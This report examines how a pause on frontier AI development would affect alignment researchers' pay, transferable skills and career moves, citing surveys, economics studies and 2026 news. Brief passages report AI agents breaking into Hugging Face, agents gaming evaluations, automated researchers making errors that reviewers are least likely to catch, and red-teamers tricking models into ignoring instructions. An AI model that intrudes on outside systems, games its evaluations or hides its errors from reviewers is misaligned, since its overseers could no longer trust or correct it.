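Frontier labs pay so much partly because a single researcher's work can reach an enormous market. Epoch AI explains the pay of AI stars with the "superstar effect", an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen. ChatGPT has almost a billion users and runs on a handful of models, so one person's small improvement can be worth a great deal. The labs can't easily replace that person with two slightly weaker researchers, because they have the computing power for only a limited number of experiments and need people who can choose the right ones.

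Competition raises pay further. If a company believes that the first to automate much of human work will earn trillions of dollars, it will pay heavily for a slightly better chance of being first. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. A pause on all frontier labs would remove much of the reason to pay for that knowledge or for a better chance of being first, at least until companies expected the pause to end.

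A pause would also put thousands of capabilities researchers on the job market at once. If many of them applied to the same banks and software companies, pay there could fall too. It would fall less if companies in countries that had not paused kept recruiting.

The drop from $600,000 to $350,000 in the example could come entirely from stock. A package of $350,000 in salary and $250,000 in shares would fall that far if the shares became worthless.

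Lab shares might not lose value in every kind of pause. If one company stopped alone, its customers could move to competitors with better models. If all the labs had to stop, each could keep selling its existing models without a competitor releasing a better one, and would save the cost of training successors. But investors have priced these companies for rapid growth. OpenAI was reportedly valued at $830 billion in February 2026. By late September, it was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Reuters. A long pause would probably lower that valuation because it would forbid many of the models that investors expect.

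### Unvested stock and money already made

Employees usually have to wait for their company stock to vest, or become theirs to keep, and they lose any unvested shares if they resign. A researcher with $1 million in stock due to vest next year has a strong reason to stay until then, even if a pause has left them little to do.

Unvested stock keeps people at a company, but not necessarily in safety work. A lab could move an alignment researcher to its product team, and the researcher might accept the transfer to keep the shares. The safety field would then lose a researcher who was still at the same company.

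A pause that reduced the share price would also weaken this incentive. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it can lose all its value if the market price falls below that price. Recent recruits would suffer most because their fixed prices are usually the highest, while early employees could still make a large profit.

CTech reports that in December 2025 OpenAI dropped a rule requiring employees to stay for six months before they could exercise their options. Anthropic still had a six-month wait in September 2026, according to a former employee.

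Stock that people have already sold has a different effect, because they keep the money whatever happens to the company. Someone with $5 million after tax can spend 4 per cent of it a year, or $200,000, which equals the safety salary in the example. That person could do alignment research unpaid, or retire. A rich researcher may have a very high mission value in dollars because extra income no longer matters much, but may also value free time highly.

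Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion. Anthropic has also let employees sell some of their shares.

A stock-market listing would make it much easier for employees to sell their shares, usually after an initial period in which they must hold them. Fore wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI reportedly planned to list later in the year. The Financial Times had reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for a possible listing. If a pause began before employees could sell, many would lose wealth and might need well-paid jobs. If it began a year or two after a listing, many more current and former lab employees could afford to work for little or nothing, and some could fund other people's safety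 research.

### Evidence from scientists who gave up pay

The best-known study of whether scientists accept lower pay for the work they prefer is Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Stern looked at job offers to biologists finishing their postdoctoral training. Some employers let scientists publish and pursue questions that interested them, while others gave them less freedom.

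Stern compared different job offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom, which makes a simple comparison of salaries misleading. Jobs that allowed publication paid roughly a quarter less. Ability cannot explain a difference between two offers that one person received at the same time, so this is good evidence for the general idea behind the decision rule.

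However, the discount is much smaller than the gap in the worked example. A quarter of the $600,000 outside pay is $150,000, while researchers in the example would give up $400,000, or two-thirds. If $150,000 were the mean mission value, only 7 per cent would stay at first and 37 per cent after the pause.

Stern's discount may understate what many scientists would have given up. Employers needed to offer only enough to fill their posts, so a biologist who would have accepted half the pay gave up only a quarter of it. The discount could also overstate how much scientists valued the science itself, because publishing helps people get better jobs later. A researcher who believes that AI could kill everyone may give up more than a biologist who enjoys writing papers. Stern's results support the view that scientists trade pay for work they prefer, but they do not show how much pay alignment researchers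 would give up.

Two resignations in 2026 are more relevant to the question. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR and announced the move in September. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote that he had enjoyed his work and "turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI". He made the choice because he thought the stakes were so high, and said there was a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years.

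Engels did not disclose his offers or his METR salary. METR's salaries overlap with those for alignment researchers at the labs, so he probably gave up mostly stock. If the labs offered him about $1 million and METR pays him within its advertised range, he gave up roughly $500,000 to $700,000 a year.

If the rejected jobs were in capabilities research, his mission value is at least that large. But he came from a safety team, so they may well have been safety jobs. In that case his decision shows how much he valued working at an independent organisation rather than what he would give up to stay in the field. Either way, at least one lab safety researcher was willing to accept nonprofit pay.

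Jacob Coxon fits the rule less well. He spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. So he was mainly a capabilities researcher. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he switched to safety research at Anthropic only a week before he resigned, and that the financial cost barely affected his decision.

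Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his stock would have started to vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns stock in OpenAI, which may have made the loss easier to bear. Anthropic has not published the size of his award. If it was similar to OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year, he would have received about $750,000 by staying two more months.

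The decision rule would have predicted that Coxon would stay, since his new job combined safety work with lab pay. He left because he thought neither company was acting responsibly. A fuller rule would subtract the value a researcher places on not working for a particular employer. Coxon's complaint was that the labs were racing towards superintelligence, so a pause might reduce this objection. Some people who would now refuse safety work at a frontier lab might then accept it.

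Other researchers have resigned for similar reasons. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind at about the same time as Engels, warning that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research. Mills notes that earlier departures over safety, particularly from Google, came after years of work and so presumably after the researchers' stock had vested.

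These people are unlikely to be typical. Reporters notice when someone gives up hundreds of thousands of dollars by resigning, but a researcher who has doubts and waits for the next vesting date usually tells nobody. Those who resigned also all did so while AI companies were hiring heavily, so they could expect to find another well-paid job if they changed their minds. Finding one would be harder during a pause, and some researchers might hold on to whatever job they had.

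## Which alignment skills transfer to other work

A researcher can count on finding another well-paid job only if other employers want the same skills. In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills, which are useful to many employers, from specific skills, which are useful to only one. Programming is a general skill, while knowledge of a company's own training software is specific. People with mostly general skills can leave without losing much pay. If their skills are mostly specific, they would earn less elsewhere and their employer would have to teach those skills to a replacement, so both sides have a reason to stay together.

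Later economists also identified skills that are specific to a field. For example, an alignment researcher may know which ways of detecting deception in a model have failed. That knowledge is valuable at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or a university, but not at a bank.

Edward Lazear pointed out that a mixture of skills can be specialised even when each skill is general, because employers weight them differently. In 2026, for example, MATS, a fellowship that trains about 120 AI safety researchers at a time, scored the technical ability of applicants for experimental research by weighting machine-learning engineering at 50 per cent, software engineering at 30 per cent and mathematics at 20 per cent. An imaginary applicant with marks of 90, 60 and 50 in those skills would score 73. A software company that weighted them at 20, 70 and 10 per cent would give the same person 65.

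MATS also reduced an applicant's research score by 15 per cent for experience in an adjacent area and by 40 per cent for experience in a distant one. These discounts are rules of thumb for people moving into alignment, but a bank might discount an alignment researcher's papers at least as heavily.

### Five kinds of alignment work

Security engineers would probably lose the least by leaving. At a frontier lab, they stop outsiders from stealing models and keep the lab's own AI agents out of systems they shouldn't access. Banks, cloud providers and governments also need people who can control access to computers and detect intruders. A security engineer who moves to a bank mainly loses familiarity with the lab's network.

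Researchers who train models on human feedback have some of the skills that AI companies want most. People compare a model's answers, and the researchers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers developed the method to make models follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that "all safety work is capabilities work". Such a researcher could join a capabilities team, or any company that adapts language models for its customers, with almost no retraining, but would leave behind the lab's comparison data and its software for large training runs.

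A pause would remove some of these jobs. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose systems, so the job that best fits a human-feedback researcher might become illegal. Adapting existing models for customers would remain legal as long as any further training stayed within the treaty's limit.

Evaluators measure what models can do and how they behave, and red-teamers attack models to find their weaknesses. Someone who can trick a model into ignoring its instructions could test a bank's customer-service chatbot, or work for a cybersecurity firm or an auditor. Far fewer employers, mostly labs and governments, need someone who can test whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

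Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out how it produces its answers. Capabilities teams can use this work to diagnose a training run that went wrong, and university departments value it as science. Banks have to explain some lending decisions, but they usually use simpler models, for which older statistical methods are enough. An interpretability researcher who joined a bank would still use programming and statistics, but would have little use for detailed knowledge of how language models represent ideas.

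Mathematical theorists try to prove things about how AI systems learn or how an ideal agent would behave. Trading firms, university departments and companies that prove software correct want people with this training, but almost no business would pay for the theorems themselves. Academic posts are also scarce, as American mathematicians found when their Soviet colleagues arrived in the 1990s.

The ratings below are judgements about how well each skill fits other jobs. They say nothing about how many vacancies there would be.

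| Skill | Capabilities research | AI products | Security | Finance | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong | Little |
| Training on human feedback | Strong | Strong | Little | Some | Some |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Some | Strong | Strong | Some | Some |
| Interpretability | Some | Some | Little | Some | Strong |
| Mathematical theory | Some | Little | Some | Strong | Strong |

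### Detector physicists and weapons designers

A physicist who designed detectors for the Super Collider knew about particle sensors, fast electronics and how to find a few interesting collisions among billions. Wall Street would pay for the statistics and programming, but only a handful of laboratories needed the knowledge of sensors. Most alignment researchers could use more of their expertise in a new job, because a large commercial industry uses the same models, programming tools and chips as they do. This also makes it easier for them to leave safety work.

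Nuclear weapons designers had fewer choices. Their only lawful employers were a few government laboratories, and secrecy laws stopped them from using much of what they knew anywhere else. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in the 1990s that designers learned much of their craft by working beside experienced colleagues and could not fully write it down. Their skill in simulating extremely hot, dense matter was still useful in astrophysics and fusion research.

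Alignment research also depends on learning from colleagues. Kidd writes that training a researcher often requires an apprenticeship with "illegible knowledge transfer" from a small group of mentors. But alignment researchers publish much of their work, and few hold secrets comparable to a bomb design.

### Where trained researchers have gone

The most detailed career data on alignment researchers come from a MATS survey of its own alumni. In 2024 MATS asked people from its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, about their work, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment or in AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from untrusted models. Another 29 per cent did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4 per cent) worked on capabilities.

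MATS first published a figure of 7 per cent for capabilities work, then removed people outside the survey's scope. Two more alumni who worked on capabilities replied late. Including them would give three out of 74, or 4 per cent, but MATS considers that figure misleading because it would still leave out other late replies.

The missing replies matter more than the correction. About 85 alumni did not answer, and people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. The true share who worked in alignment could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents did, to 90 per cent, if all of them did.

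By 2026, MATS was telling applicants that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Another MATS recruitment notice limits the figure to alumni who graduated before 2025. Neither notice gives the share working on capabilities or explains how MATS counted alumni it could not trace. In 2024, MATS said it was looking up where each alumnus worked, usually from public information. If the 80 per cent figure comes from that search, missing replies affect it less than they affect the survey.

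A third set of figures, from another MATS alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025, is less useful. MATS received 123 replies but warns that they came disproportionately from engaged and successful people. Its analysis puts all 18 respondents from one recent cohort at frontier labs and 17 of them at AI safety organisations, so its figures for labs are unreliable.

In the survey, 32 alumni said that the programme improved their skills, 30 that it strengthened their CV, 24 that it gave them professional connections and 21 that it gave them a reference from a mentor. Connections and references are partly specific to the field. A letter from a well-known alignment researcher can help an applicant at METR but may make no difference at a hedge fund.

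All these people chose to train for safety work, and they looked for jobs while the field was growing. Their careers show that most alumni who can find safety work take it, but this is weak evidence of what they would do if that work disappeared. Kidd thinks a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job is the best option for many people whom safety organisations reject. This suggests that they have other options, even if many of them find those options disappointing.

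Much larger datasets cover AI workers in general. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses employment records from 2010 to 2022 to follow people who left AI jobs for other firms. The top tenth of hiring firms took 56 per cent of these people in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022. Seven of the ten most central American firms in the network were technology companies, and the other three were JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors.

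This is good evidence that AI experience is useful outside the AI industry. But Li and colleagues identified AI jobs by keywords and did not separate safety researchers from other AI workers. Their data also end in 2022, before most of the recent growth of the frontier labs.

### What researchers leave behind

Researchers who leave a frontier lab lose access to its unreleased models and most of its computing power. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that people outside the labs still produce excellent interpretability research on freely available models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. But he thinks access to the frontier matters more for research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

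Both kinds of work appear in an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents searched for training methods that make models safer. In the main experiments, the agents worked on small, freely available models, and each training run took about half an hour on one chip. The code is public, so an outsider could continue the work. MATS gives each fellow $12,000 for computing, which would pay for about 8,000 such runs if the chip cost $3 an hour to rent.

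In another experiment, an agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Researchers who left Anthropic could not continue that experiment elsewhere, because only Anthropic has the model.

If alignment researchers left a lab, their knowledge of what it has tried would also go out of date. The law may forbid them to tell a new employer about the experiments they remember.

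### Legal limits on joining a rival

California refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor after they leave, so a researcher can quit OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. Since 2024, California law has also voided such clauses when employees signed them in other states. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationwide that year, but a federal court in Texas blocked the rule and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025. Many other states still enforce them.

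Californian employers can still sue over trade secrets, which may include unpublished code, training methods and experimental results. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI accused a former engineer of copying confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI, and a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. Without evidence of such copying, a former employer would struggle to stop a move, because California's courts reject the argument that someone in a new job would inevitably use their old employer's secrets.

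British employers have more power because they can enforce non-compete clauses that a court considers reasonable. Senior employees also often have to give several months' notice, and an employer may put them on "garden leave" during that time, paying them but keeping them away from work. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete clauses of up to a year for some staff in Britain.

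Courts in both countries let people use the general skill and experience they gained in a job, but not their employer's secrets. An interpretability researcher can therefore use the skills built over years of practice anywhere, but not a former employer's unpublished results.

These rules would mostly slow moves between competing labs. A non-compete clause is much harder to use against someone who joins a university or the AI Security Institute, because neither sells a competing product. Some displaced lab researchers in Britain could therefore move into public or nonprofit safety work, at least until their clauses expired.

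### Research by AI systems

AI systems that do research could lower the value of some of these skills. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception or flattering the user, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tested it, read the others' results and tried again. The best method for deception closed 82 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the best method for flattery closed 26 per cent.

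Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked in technical safety for at least a year, and for two and a half years on average. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

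An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one person for eight hours. The $960 doesn't include the chips for training or the human work of building the tests.

The contest favoured the agents. They could learn from their results, while each human idea got only one attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and preserved the model's other abilities, but a second attempt might have succeeded on some of these. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, so luck raised it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at frontier labs might have done better.

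The agents also had clear scores to improve, which much alignment research lacks. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research on harder problems will contain errors that nobody detects. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents that share a model may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

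Anthropic's measure of its own research covers a wider range of work. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means Claude can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area.

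Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveats that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to judge AI-generated work carries risks. The figure also measures tasks rather than jobs, so a researcher whose routine tasks pass to Claude may simply do more research.

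People who can direct and check these systems may become more valuable. Anthropic says the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can use without gaming them. Kidd expects that within a year or two safety organisations will most want managers with research experience, although they were still mainly hiring researchers who run experiments when he spoke, around the start of 2026.

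Higher pay for supervisors does not necessarily mean many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, but passes only about 50 of the most serious cases to humans.

Automation could affect junior and senior researchers differently. Suppose a funder supports 100 projects, each with one lead and four junior researchers, all paid $150 an hour, so that each project costs $750 an hour. If four agents costing $4 an hour each replaced the junior researchers, the cost per project would fall to $166 an hour, and the same budget would pay for about 450 projects. Total employment would fall only from 500 people to about 450, but all the remaining jobs would be for leads.

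The funder would probably struggle to find 450 good leads, and competition for them would raise their pay. If it could find only 150, employment would fall by 70 per cent. The example leaves out computing costs. It also assumes that agents can do everything a junior researcher does, but Chen and colleagues tested agents only on problems with a clear score.

Of all alignment skills, AI companies can most directly use training models to behave better, but the agents in this experiment practised it too. A junior researcher who specialises in it may therefore find that few of the many companies that could use the skill are hiring. Designing evaluations looks safer, since someone has to decide what the agents should try to improve.

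Organisations that stop hiring junior researchers may also run short of leads later, because people usually learn to direct research by first doing it under someone else. A shortage would matter most if a halt lasted decades, because many of today's leads would retire before it ended.

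## How a small research community breaks up or moves together

The average technical safety organisation on McAleese's list has fewer than nine people. Often only one or two teams of that size work on a given problem, and a few departures can end the work.

Suppose five people work on a problem and each has a 30 per cent chance of leaving, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of them leave is 16 per cent. If fifty people worked on the problem, the chance of losing more than half would be about one in a thousand. In a field of 600 people divided into 120 equal teams, on average about 20 teams would lose most of their members, even though 70 per cent of researchers would stay.

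A small community can lose a line of research by bad luck, but colleagues don't decide independently whether to leave. They hear the same news, and many would rather keep working together than stay with a particular employer. If a group of five all leave for the same place, their research can continue there. One employer can easily hire five people, or fifty, whereas no company could have hired the 400,000 who worked on Apollo.

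### A few employers in two cities

According to McAleese's figures, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute together employ about 135 technical safety workers, or 22 per cent of the field. The other organisations average about seven people each.

Nobody seems to have published a count of alignment researchers by city, but office addresses give a fair idea of where they work. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. METR, FAR.AI, MIRI and MATS are across the bay in Berkeley, as is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrusted models under control. Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute have their main offices in London. These two account for about 80 of McAleese's 604 workers, though some of DeepMind's safety researchers work in California.

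A researcher who loses a job in Berkeley can apply to half a dozen safety organisations without moving house, and former colleagues can keep meeting after they change employers. But an American pause or a Californian law would affect all the local labs at once.

### What became of five displaced groups

Alignment researchers have been displaced several times. Those cases are the closest evidence on where they would go if it happened again, although the public record is good only for people who were already well known.

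**The founders of Anthropic (2020–2021).** Anthropic began when a group left OpenAI over governance concerns, according to WSFL, a Florida television station. The company usually names seven founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. In May 2021, investors led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn invested $124 million, which paid for staff and computing. Olah continued his interpretability research there. Anthropic also trained frontier models, so the move created both a competitor to OpenAI and a large employer of safety researchers.

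Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, left at about the same time but did not join them. He founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, whose model-testing team later became METR.

**The FTX Future Fund.** The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed this philanthropic fund. By the summer of 2022 it had made more than 260 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, in AI safety and other areas. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the five people who ran or advised the fund resigned together. Avital Balwit went to Anthropic and Leopold Aschenbrenner to OpenAI's Superalignment team. Nick Beckstead later co-founded the Secure AI Project, a policy nonprofit. Ketan Ramakrishnan became a law professor at Yale, and the philosopher William MacAskill continued his research at Oxford.

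The larger displacement was among the people who depended on the fund's grants, and nobody seems to have traced them. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest donor, invited affected grantees to apply for replacement money. McAleese's estimate of the technical workforce doubled between 2022 and 2025 despite the fund's collapse, though some individuals may have given up.

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied the risks of advanced AI from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. The university's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. Three of its best-known researchers stayed close to their old subjects. Bostrom founded a nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, Toby Ord moved to an AI governance group elsewhere in Oxford, and Anders Sandberg took a post at the Institute for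 Futures Studies in Stockholm. Public records do not give a next job for everyone else.

Most of the damage came before the closure. The institute said it had lost lead researchers and a promising group of junior ones because of the freeze. One team, the Centre for the Governance of AI, left intact in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. A count of the staff on the last day would leave out all these people.

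**The Superalignment team (May 2024).** OpenAI set up this team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, then disbanded it about a year later, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the team's best-known paper, had twelve authors, who serve here as a sample. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, went to Anthropic, as did Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu. Sutskever founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence. Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar continued to do safety research at OpenAI. OpenAI had dismissed Pavel Izmailov and Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Izmailov later worked at Anthropic and New York University, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. The other two authors' next jobs are unclear.

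Only some of OpenAI's safety staff wrote the paper. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from the company's governance team, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 16 people there still worked on the safety of highly capable AI, down from about 30.

**Firings and a resignation at OpenAI (October 2026).** OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that all three worked on safety and that two had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns. The three deny leaking anything and call the company's reasons a pretext. David Robinson resigned in the same period, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges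 nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). News coverage that month named no new employer for any of the four.

It is too early to say whether the dismissed researchers will leave the field. A dismissal over confidential information could make other labs wary, since they also have designs to protect, but nonprofits may be more willing to hire them. Balesni said that OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, of leaking to a news site. Greenblatt denies leaking. The nonprofit METR has since hired him, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

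| Group | People | Safety work at same employer | Another lab | Nonprofit, university or government | Left the field | Not traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTX Future Fund team | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 (grantees not counted) |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 (other staff not counted) |
| Superalignment paper's authors | 12 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
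| OpenAI, October 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 31 | 3 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Aschenbrenner appears twice, so the table covers 30 people. Of the 25 cases with a known outcome, 15 led to another lab and only one clearly led out of the field. At least six of the 15 moved into alignment research at the new lab: Olah, Aschenbrenner in his first move, and the four who went from Superalignment to Anthropic within months. Most of the others went into management, policy or building models.

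All 25 found work while other labs were hiring. Fifteen of them went to other labs, and a pause covering all frontier labs would make such jobs harder to get. If none of those 15 had found other safety work, 16 of the 25 would have left the field instead of one. That assumption is extreme, because nonprofits would surely have wanted some of them. The sample also leaves out lesser-known people, who are harder to trace and probably had fewer offers.

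### Later moves and moves within a company

The table records one move for each displacement, but some people soon moved again. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. The following February he joined Thinking Machines, a general AI start-up less well known for safety than Anthropic. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, also went to Thinking Machines, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

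A researcher can also leave safety work without changing employers. Obsolete reports that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up running OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, and became an intern on a team building healthcare applications. A spokesperson said that he would probably stay involved in preparedness in some way. When OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, its head, Miles Brundage, left for nonprofit policy work and the company reassigned the rest of the team.

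Aleksander Madry ran Preparedness at OpenAI until mid-2024, when the company moved him to research on reasoning. He left in May 2026 to work on how AI could change the economy, then announced in October that he was coming back to work on safety, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). He said that AI progress had entered a different phase since he left. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked him to return, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). Anyone who checked that summer would have counted him as scattered. His case also suggests that some people's mission value rises with the danger they see, so a pause that made AI seem safer might keep people like him away.

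There is little information about where others who left in 2026 went. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left as the company merged safety into research (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Earlier, in February, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research, resigned from Anthropic. Sharma wrote that he hoped to study poetry.

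### When a team stays together

Anthropic's founders raised money quickly, and the people who left already trusted their leaders. Leike's move to Anthropic had a similar effect on a smaller scale, because former colleagues could join an alignment team that already had salaries and computing power. The Future of Humanity Institute's researchers had no single employer ready to take them all. They went to separate institutes, which kept them in the field but broke up a group that had worked together for years.

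Timing seems to matter as much as the amount of money. The governance team left Oxford three years before the institute closed, while its members still worked together. After a long hiring freeze, there may be only individuals left to rescue. If a pause began with months of uncertainty about which jobs would survive, the most employable researchers could leave one at a time before any funder made an offer to the group.

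Moving together has a drawback for the field. When four of a team's twelve authors join the same company, their old employer has fewer people who can object to its plans, and the new one has more people with similar views. The remaining staff at OpenAI could still consult outsiders, but the October dismissals may have discouraged them. Korbak said he was hearing that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI says it remains committed to bringing in outside assessors and that many of its researchers already work with such groups.

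### What a departure does to the colleagues who stay

Comparing researchers before and after a colleague leaves can mislead, because people often leave teams that are already in trouble. Sudden deaths avoid this problem. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) studied 112 leading American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active in research. It followed their surviving coauthors, in 5,267 scientist-coauthor pairs, and compared them with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors had not died.

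After a star scientist died, coauthors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by 5 to 8 per cent. It fell even when papers written with the star were excluded, though by less. The fall became statistically clear only three or four years after the death, perhaps because coauthors were still using the star's last ideas and grants. Output showed no sign of recovery. The average star had 47 coauthors. If each lost 5 to 8 per cent, their combined loss equalled the entire output of two to four average coauthors, on top of the loss of the star's own work.

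Working in the same place as the dead scientist made no measurable difference to coauthors' losses. Those whose subjects were closest to the scientist's lost more, 12.2 per cent, though the data could not rule out equal losses for all coauthors. Azoulay and colleagues also tested whether the stars had mattered because they could steer grants towards their friends. Coauthors suffered more if the star was heavily cited, but not if the star had close ties to funding panels. The evidence therefore favours lost ideas over lost patronage as the explanation.

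Productivity may be a poor guide to which departures hurt most. Oettl studied the deaths of 149 scientists and measured how helpful each had been by the acknowledgments they received in other people's papers. When a very helpful scientist died, the quality of their coauthors' work fell. Some alignment researchers are helpful in this way, publishing little but improving other people's drafts.

Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, studied a much larger and more brutal shock and found no loss of productivity among local colleagues. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing academics who were Jewish or whose politics it distrusted. Within two years German universities had lost 13.6 per cent of their physicists, 13.1 per cent of their chemists and 18.3 per cent of their mathematicians, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Onozuka (2012), a Japanese review of the study,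 explains that some departments lost more than half their scholars while others lost nobody.

Waldinger collected data on scientists in these subjects at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and compared those who remained in badly hit departments with those in untouched ones. Losing many colleagues, or very good ones, had no detectable effect on a scientist's productivity. This also held within narrower groups, such as the theoretical physicists in one department.

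The results differ largely because the researchers studied different kinds of colleagues. Azoulay and colleagues followed people who had written papers together, often from different cities. Waldinger's published result is about people who worked in the same building, many of whom had never collaborated. An earlier draft, Waldinger (2008), also covered coauthors and found that losing one of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by 12.5 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry, which agrees fairly well with Azoulay and colleagues' result. These coauthor estimates deserve somewhat less weight because they appear in the working papers but not in the abstract of the published article.

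The German losses were larger even though the lost coauthors were only average, possibly because a modern life scientist has dozens of other collaborators while a physicist in 1933 had few. Most of the dismissed scientists also went abroad, and Onozuka notes that they almost stopped working with colleagues who had stayed. Waldinger's draft found that only recent collaborations mattered, but Azoulay and colleagues found no significant difference between recent and older ones.

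The study of coauthors is a closer comparison for alignment research, because alignment researchers often collaborate across employers. Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Their coauthors included Wang and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Someone at Anthropic may depend more on one of these coauthors than on most people in their own office.

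If a central researcher with ten close coauthors left alignment for a bank, and each coauthor's output fell by 12.2 per cent, the field would lose the work of 1.2 researchers in addition to the one who left. The field should lose much less if the researcher moved to another safety organisation, because he or she could still publish and answer questions. Secrecy can make such a move more like leaving the field. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access much like its own employees have, but told employees not to share model designs with them. Two former teammates at competing labs may be able to discuss even less.

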